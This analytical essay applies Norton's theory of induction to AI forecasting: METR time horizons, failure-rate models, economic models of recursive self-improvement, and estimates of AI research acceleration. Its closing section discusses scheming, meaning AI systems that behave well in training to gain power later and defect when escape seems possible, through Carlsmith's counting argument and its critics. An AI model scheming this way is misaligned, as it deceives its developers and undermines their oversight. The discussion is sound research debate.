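The choice of period moves the first date by a year and the second by two. A 20% error in the starting point matters less, because it is a third of a doubling, or one to two months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR found stronger engineers for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

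The choice of tasks makes more difference. For the period since 2023, METR's original suite of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, while the newer suite gave 131. The newer suite lowered the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

"Use the longest record" and "use the most recent record" are both general rules, and neither works everywhere. A forecaster needs a fact about what changed around 2024. One explanation that fits the horizons is that developers began to use much more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that a program can check. If so, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute, because that share can't keep rising. Another explanation that fits is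 that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, in which case the faster rate could last or increase.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a fact about why agents fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its probability of success is then

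p = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50% horizon h is a half-life. This would happen if a task were a long series of steps and the agent had to get every one right. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon would be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

times the 50% horizon.

Even if it is true, this fact can't determine which doubling time to use, because it relates a single model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and doesn't describe how fast the failure rate falls from one model to the next. It would still be very useful, because most work requires an agent to succeed far more than half the time, and METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon directly.

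In the first comparison, METR's estimated horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error of his prediction. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures for the same model as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The two ratios fall on either side of Ord's prediction, so this model is a poor test of it.

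Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, which gives a ratio of 0.09 between the 80% and 50% horizons. Some of this gap may come from the fitting. METR (2026) cautions, in its notes on the limitations of time horizons, that both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable constants. Better performance on very long tasks can flatten that curve and lower a model's 80% horizon. However, other models also fall below the prediction. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to five leading models on the original suite. The slopes imply ratios of about 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5, and below 0.25 for the other three.

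Later systems provide a test that doesn't depend on METR's curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If agents failed at a single constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, which would give 21% for the longer tasks. In March the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, where a constant rate would give 5%. In both months, success fell with length more slowly than a single constant rate predicts.

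Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

p = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and seems to fall as a task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of k makes a large difference at high success rates. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes if k is 1 and 50 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

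But a curve with k below 1 doesn't show that the failure rate falls within any task. Ord had already given another possible explanation in a 2025 footnote, which is that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Even if the failure rate is constant within each task, the overall rate then falls over time, because the agents that haven't yet failed are mostly working on the easier tasks.

An invented case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 37 minutes and the other half have one of 800 hours. Every task then has a constant failure rate, yet the overall 50% horizon is about 290 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 27 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. If the share of tasks with the 800-hour half-life increases from 50% to 51%, the 80% horizon rises by only a minute, but the 50% horizon rises to 23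 hours.

Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with b no greater than 1 could come from a mixture of constant rates, so a better fit to such a curve can't settle whether each task has a constant rate. Repeated attempts at the same task can help. If each task has its own constant rate, and difficulty is distributed the same way at every task length, then requiring four successes in four attempts is equivalent to making the task four times as long, and should shrink the 50% horizon by a factor of four. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon shrank by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.

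That result and Zhao's own estimates for the five leading models suggest that failure rates rise as a task goes on. On METR's newer suite, however, the evidence disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. Even a rising rate may mean only that longer tasks contain harder steps. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

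Ord's proposal was a provisional hypothesis in Norton's sense, and it was precise enough to test. A single constant failure rate for all tasks doesn't fit the data. Each task may still have a roughly constant rate of its own, but a forecaster would then need to know how difficulty varies among tasks, and the time they take humans doesn't show that.

### Whether task length is a uniform kind

If tasks of a given length were as alike as samples of bismuth, rather than as varied as samples of wax, an agent that completed half of the tasks tested would have about an even chance of completing any other task of that length.

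Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a sign that they are not alike. When a model attempts the same task several times, its attempts usually all succeed or all fail. If length determined the chance of success, about 60% of these sets of attempts should be unanimous, but 83% were. A 50% success rate at some length therefore describes a group of tasks, many of which the model nearly always completes or nearly always fails. (Attempts may also share a cause of failure, such as a fault in the testing software, though Zhao's check found no clear sign of that.)

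Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which models completed it, then compared that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily on either side. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look equally large on METR's chart. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the same relation between length and difficulty should hold for longer ones. A forecast about month-long tasks depends on that relation continuing to hold, as well as the doubling time.

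Across METR's suite as a whole, human time is still a good predictor of difficulty, unlike the name "wax", which is a poor predictor of melting point. In some other areas, human time is a poor predictor too. Nguyen and Fithian mention that it had little connection with whether models succeeded when METR tried to extend its method to questions about videos, and that a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks found the same. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also warns that the data behind many of the other benchmarks are less robust than METR's own.

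The trend on software tasks may also be regular because of what developers choose to work on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models, and most of them involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers deliberately train models to do. Completing one or two more of those tasks would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

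Success rates vary widely by type of work, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

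Task length is therefore closer to wax than to bismuth, although METR's suite is a fairly consistent blend. The general growth in ability doesn't depend on assuming that tasks of the same length are alike. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them to hours, the points almost coincided with METR's after rescaling. But the evidence doesn't support reading a horizon of 167 hours as the ability to do whatever a person can do in a month.

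Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures support the first claim. An agent with a 16-hour half-life would complete 88% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks about that long. The comparison is rough, since the agents differ and OpenAI estimated its task lengths.

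The second claim is less clear. In October OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles, the length of task that agents complete at a fixed success rate doubled between 1.5 and 2.3 times in those seven months, or about once every three to five months. That is close to METR's faster rates. Naam's argument concerns the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. For OpenAI's agents, that length grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. Both results can be true if agents improve faster on tasks they usually fail than on tasks they nearly always complete.

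### A steadier index and a sudden jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Like Nguyen and Fithian's method, it estimates the tests' difficulty and the models' ability together. It doesn't express ability in hours or any other outside unit, so it can use far more tests than METR does, but a point on the index has no direct meaning.

The index has risen fairly steadily in recent years. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, o1 (December 2024) at 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. The increase was about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1 and about 16 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The index averages over many benchmarks, so a surprising result on one of them hardly changes it. This makes it easier to extrapolate than a single benchmark score,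 but less informative about any particular task.

Its steadiness also depends on which models it includes. In November METR published an investigation of Anthropic, which had given METR access to unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that with public models alone, one could see a single step upwards and no change in the underlying rate.

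METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If that is right, forecasters have a reason to prefer the recent rate to the older ones. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) repeats two of METR's cautions, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the case properly.

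ARC-AGI-3 shows that a single benchmark can mislead. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that leading models scored at most 0.5% around its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Someone who saw only the March score could not have told whether models were months or years from success, because the score could be near zero in either case.

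On a log-odds scale the rise looks almost straight, at about one unit a month both before and after July. But there are only three scores, each from a different model, and nobody had a reason in March to choose that scale. GPT-6 Astra also got two very different scores on the same day, 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Forecasting either score would have required facts about the software as well as the model.

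## Economic facts about research, investment and adoption

AI companies use AI systems to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for their next systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which add to it again. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, forecasts that extend past trends could turn out much too slow. Whether growth runs away depends on how strong the loop is. Chip design has had a similar loop for decades, because engineers use computers to design chips, and it has not led to runaway growth.

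### A model of research that speeds itself up

Economists often describe research with this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the level of software, which researchers can measure by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given ability. E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvement becomes as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

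g = E^λ / A^β

If the number of human researchers stays fixed and β is positive, growth slows as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that effort is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting E = cA into the equation gives

g = c^λ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β. If they are equal, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. For example, after a 100-fold improvement in software, the growth rate would be 2.5 times its starting value if λ − β is 0.2, and 40% of that value if λ − β is −0.2.

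In the accelerating case, A becomes infinite in a finite time. If software starts out improving threefold a year and λ − β is 0.2, this takes about four and a half years. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then. At most, the equation supports the prediction that progress would accelerate until it was limited by something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips.

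### Diminishing returns to research

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that research productivity had fallen in many industries. Chip makers kept doubling the density of transistors about every two years, but by 2014 this took around 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. People often cite this result against runaway growth, but it doesn't show that β exceeds λ. When progress is steady, effort has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which means that

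λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, a ratio of about 5. If chips had done the research themselves, with effort proportional to density, progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom's figures give a ratio of about a third. Returns to research seem to vary by domain, as Norton would expect, so a forecaster needs the figure for AI software.

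Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the available estimates of software progress. They use the estimate that better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Staff numbers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of software's growth rate to theirs is about 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown. Other estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to 10-fold, which would give ratios of 0.4 and 2.1.

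### Whether more researchers can make up for less compute

The simple equation treats research effort as one quantity, but AI research takes both thinking and experiments, and experiments need chips. AI could multiply the amount of thinking much faster than companies can build data centres. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore replace E with

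F = (γKˢ + (1 − γ)Lˢ)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is the combined labour of people and AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose the weights are equal and labour grows 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2.58, effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, effort doesn't quite double, and if σ is 0, it doesn't rise.

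Whitfill and Wu then ask when software would improve explosively with a fixed stock of chips, once AI systems can fully replace human researchers. In the notation used above, their conditions are:

| Substitution between compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

Under the last condition, improvements would get easier to find as software gets better, to the point that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, so whether an explosion is plausible depends largely on σ.

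The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies used far more compute per employee. A larger increase in compute per employee for a given change in relative prices implies that labour is easier to replace with compute. This method gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so an explosion looks possible.

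In their other model, which uses the same observations, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. Compute got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This model gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

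Neither result is secure. If only the amount of compute mattered, as the first model assumes, adding the size of the largest AI models to the analysis should have left σ about the same, but it changed completely. For the second model, Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

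Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was. Whitfill and Wu also report that calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first model's σ to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the boundary, though only by about one standard error.

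Both models fit the same observations, just as the two curves passed through the same three points. The observations don't license either prediction without a further fact, which is whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Kaplan's advice on model size shows that small runs can mislead. But if AI systems got steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones, the shortage of large experiments would matter less. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen teams more labour or more compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest such an experiment but acknowledge that it would be expensive.

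### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by estimating the strength of the whole loop. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even if staff, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software on AI ability

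The first is the ratio λ/β, which they take to be 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. So for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. The gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also concerns people's own tasks, which are only part of research.

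Their conclusion that the loop is below the threshold depends on which of their listed estimates one uses. Keeping their other assumptions, the strength of the loop would be:

| Yearly improvement in software | If staff are 4 times as productive | If staff are twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only the combination of the fastest software progress and the largest productivity gain crosses the threshold. But these figures are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

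A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress substantially. If staff and compute keep growing as before, a loop of strength 0.56 eventually makes software progress 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would be without AI's help. So evidence that AI has doubled the pace of progress isn't evidence that the acceleration would continue by itself.

A loop above 1 might still produce only a spurt. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, then cutting the cost of that process to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" abilities, which help with improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could keep getting better at optimising code without improving any faster at running a hospital.

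### How much research AI already does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, but it does none of the measured work fully autonomously.

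Anthropic reported these figures itself, and Claude did much of the measuring. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff do them, and had a separate Claude model grade the level of automation. Even if the grades are right, they measure who does the work, not how fast research goes. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work can also become the constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has found people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

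Before November, Anthropic had not reported a sustained doubling of its pace. thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the document published with Claude Opus 5.5, and Infobae gives 1.7 times from the one for Haiku 5.5. METR then made an outside assessment that also covered newer, unreleased models, and estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

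The doubling is uncertain even as a description of the past year. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

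Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

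Spending on AI is harder to inflate by wishful thinking. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over 250 working days.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such figures could help measure the loop. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the effect of AI ability on research effort equals the share of the budget spent on running AI multiplied by a constant, which older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. The effect could reach the 15% threshold only if the share were at least half. They have no data on the share but think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This is a second reason, independent of employees' self-reports, to think the loop is below the threshold.

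### Investment, revenue and adoption

AI can also speed up its own development by earning money. Better systems bring in more revenue, which developers can spend on more chips to train even better systems. This loop doesn't require AI to do any research. Cunningham and colleagues think it already operates within individual companies, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

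According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But outside investors rather than customers have paid for most of these companies' spending. Capital spending therefore depends on how much investors expect AI to earn, and it could fall quickly if they came to expect less, even if revenue kept rising.

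Capital spending can keep growing at this rate only if investors continue to expect large returns, chip makers expand, and builders get enough power and permission to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. Companies could also choose to slow down, as some did when they paused training in 2026.

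Revenue can't triple every year for long. An industry that earned $100 billion this year and tripled its revenue annually would earn $219 trillion in the seventh year from now, well above the world's present output. Growth could slow much sooner, because total revenue can rise quickly for reasons that don't last. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd observed in May 2026 that Anthropic accounted for the apparent acceleration in AI revenue. He noted that its growth might fall to the rate of the whole field now that it had caught up with OpenAI. A forecaster who extrapolates total revenue needs a reason to expect either another company to grow as Anthropic did or existing companies to grow faster.

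The share of US firms using AI, which the Census Bureau tracks by survey, can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to level off even if AI becomes far more useful. It also counts a firm that drafts a few letters with a chatbot the same as one that hands most of its work to AI. For this share to keep rising, firms that haven't adopted AI have to find uses worth the cost and trouble, and firms that have adopted it have to keep using it.

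Firms can also adopt AI without much changing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may not notice small gains, and firms may need years to reorganise, as they did with electricity. But a rising adoption rate doesn't by itself support a forecast of large economic effects without evidence that output rises as firms use AI more.

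### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions its defenders haven't supported. According to *Summary*, an outline of the paper, one of his reasons is that prolonged exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim, so people should give it a very low probability until they have very good evidence.

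Norton could accept the demand for evidence but not a general rule that unusual growth is improbable, because how much evidence a prediction needs depends on facts about the process. Exponential growth is normal for bacteria with plenty of food but would be astonishing in the height of a building. The forecast that AI progress will continue at its past rate also needs evidence.

Thorstad's strongest argument is that good ideas become harder to find, and even a small decline in research productivity compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. Suppose the first cycle doubles a system's ability, and each later cycle produces 20% fewer doublings than the one before. Even an unlimited number of cycles would then produce only five doublings in total, a 32-fold improvement. So it is unreasonable to assume that growth will continue just because the first few cycles went well.

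But the limit may be very high. If the first cycle produces one doubling and each later cycle produces 10% fewer doublings than the last, the total approaches ten doublings, or about a 1,000-fold improvement, despite diminishing returns at every step. Thorstad's argument refutes the claim that self-improvement must go on without limit, but to show that it would stop early, he needs to know how fast the returns fall.

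I think the best reply is that the equation already includes diminishing returns. They are why β is positive, and growth still accelerates if λ is larger than β and AI supplies effort in proportion to A. Bloom's studies concern industries where the number of researchers grew slowly, because people take decades to raise and train. Copies of an AI system need only chips and power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold. If efficiency tripled each year, this would take a little over four years.

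This reply doesn't help if σ is close to zero, because a hundred times as many researchers would then be waiting for the same experiments. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

*rebooting the singularity* defends a more modest hypothesis, that technology will progress rapidly for a period once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The evidence supports this much better than it supports growth without limit. The speed and length of that period would depend on how much an improvement in AI's research ability speeds up later research. Nobody has measured this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that existing evaluations measure only other parts of the self-improvement loop.

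## Training and the conduct of future systems

An AI system able to do most AI research might still cheat on the tasks its developers set, or work against the developers. Predicting whether it would do so requires facts about how training shapes conduct as well as ability. The most debated prediction is that advanced AI systems will behave well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) calls such systems schemers. A schemer has goals that extend beyond the current training task and understands that it is in training. It scores well partly because low scores would lead training to change it, and it might then no longer pursue its present goals.

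### Counting possible goals

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't scheming has to want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want as many paperclips as possible over all future time, or as many staples, or as much happiness. Each of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins until it is free to do something else. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument roughly as follows:

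1. Systems that score well without scheming need fairly specific goals.
2. A very wide range of long-term goals would lead a system to scheme, and therefore to score well.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. Other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith himself doubts the last step, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the individual systems counted. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that says little about where Bob ate if he may strongly prefer Mexican food. The odds depend on two ratios:

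odds of a schemer = (Nₛ / Nₙ) × (wₛ / wₙ)

Nₛ and Nₙ are the numbers of possible schemers and non-schemers that score well, and wₛ and wₙ are the average chances that training produces a given schemer or a given non-schemer. In Carlsmith's invented example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal that is not schemer-like. If one step of training can halve the range of remaining goals, a preference for non-schemers equivalent to 100 such steps would cancel that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

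He therefore relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, which he calls "unprincipled and informal". In this version, many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on long, real-world tasks.

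### The same count applied to addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992 examples. A function picked at random from these would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries. But networks trained this way learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

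Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new cases, by deliberately training networks to fail this way. In a task where guessing gives 50%, these networks were almost perfect on the training data but got less than 53% of new cases right. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although the bad solutions were often close to the good one. So training favors some of the functions that fit the data over others, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead one to expect of any method that learns.

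Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities we have no reason to distinguish get equal probability. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

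Defenders of the counting argument replied in the essay's comments that goals should not get equal weight. More settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule than a complicated one, because a simple rule leaves many parameters free to take any value. A count weighted this way correctly predicts that networks learn addition. It may still favour schemers, because many possible goals are simpler than the one the developers intended, and a capable schemer with any of them would give the right answers in training.

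One critic asked what the counting adds once the possibilities have been weighted. Most lottery tickets lose, and we can infer that a particular ticket will probably lose, but only because the draw gives every ticket the same chance. A defender replied, correctly, that one still has to add up the weighted possibilities. But the conclusion then depends on the weights, which the defenders hadn't measured.

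The critic also described an experiment in which researchers trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless other behaviours also fitted the new training. This is good evidence that training data can correct a wrong generalisation in a simple system. But this system couldn't understand that it was in training. A schemer that did understand would also pass the new levels, so the same correction might not work.

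### Why ignorance gives the goals no weights

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, published in May 2026, gives the general form of a counting argument: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect Ys, we should expect Xs. On Norton's view, the lack of a reason to expect Ys doesn't by itself support expecting Xs.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Suppose we know only that a system will acquire exactly one of three goals, A, B and C. We have no reason to favour any of them, so indifference gives all three the same degree of belief. But in complete ignorance we also have no reason to favour "B or C" over A, so "B or C" gets that same degree. Probabilities can't all be equal in this way, because if A, B and C each have a probability of one third, "B or C" has a probability of two thirds.

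Belrose and Pope respond to such paradoxes by rejecting the principle of indifference. Norton keeps the principle but rejects the assumption that ignorance must be represented by probabilities. Either response blocks the inference from the number of possible schemers to the probability that training produces a schemer.

Equal probabilities are right where facts support them. Norton's *Problems for Probability* gives the example of a die, whose faces have equal chances because manufacturers make dice as nearly perfect cubes and players roll them vigorously. But nobody designed AI training to give every possible goal the same chance.

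Norton's argument also counts against the figure of 0.1%. Showing that the number of possible schemers doesn't support a high probability gives no reason to assign a low one. Belrose and Pope do offer some facts about networks in support of their figure. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

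These are the right kind of facts, but they may not apply to current systems. A model that writes out its reasoning can work through many steps even if each step is shallow. Training can also overcome a tendency toward gradual change if a sharp change earns a higher score.

Carlsmith gives other reasons to think that training works against schemers. Schemers have to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may lower their scores, and developers could increase this disadvantage by giving them less time. Before a system understands its situation, training also penalises long-term goals whenever they lead it to give up reward. Schemers can have simpler goals, but Carlsmith thinks this advantage is small because every capable system has to represent ideas such as honesty and reward anyway. He guesses that the disadvantages of scheming outweigh the advantages, but allows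 that both may be too small to matter. Measuring these disadvantages would support a prediction much better than counting goals could.

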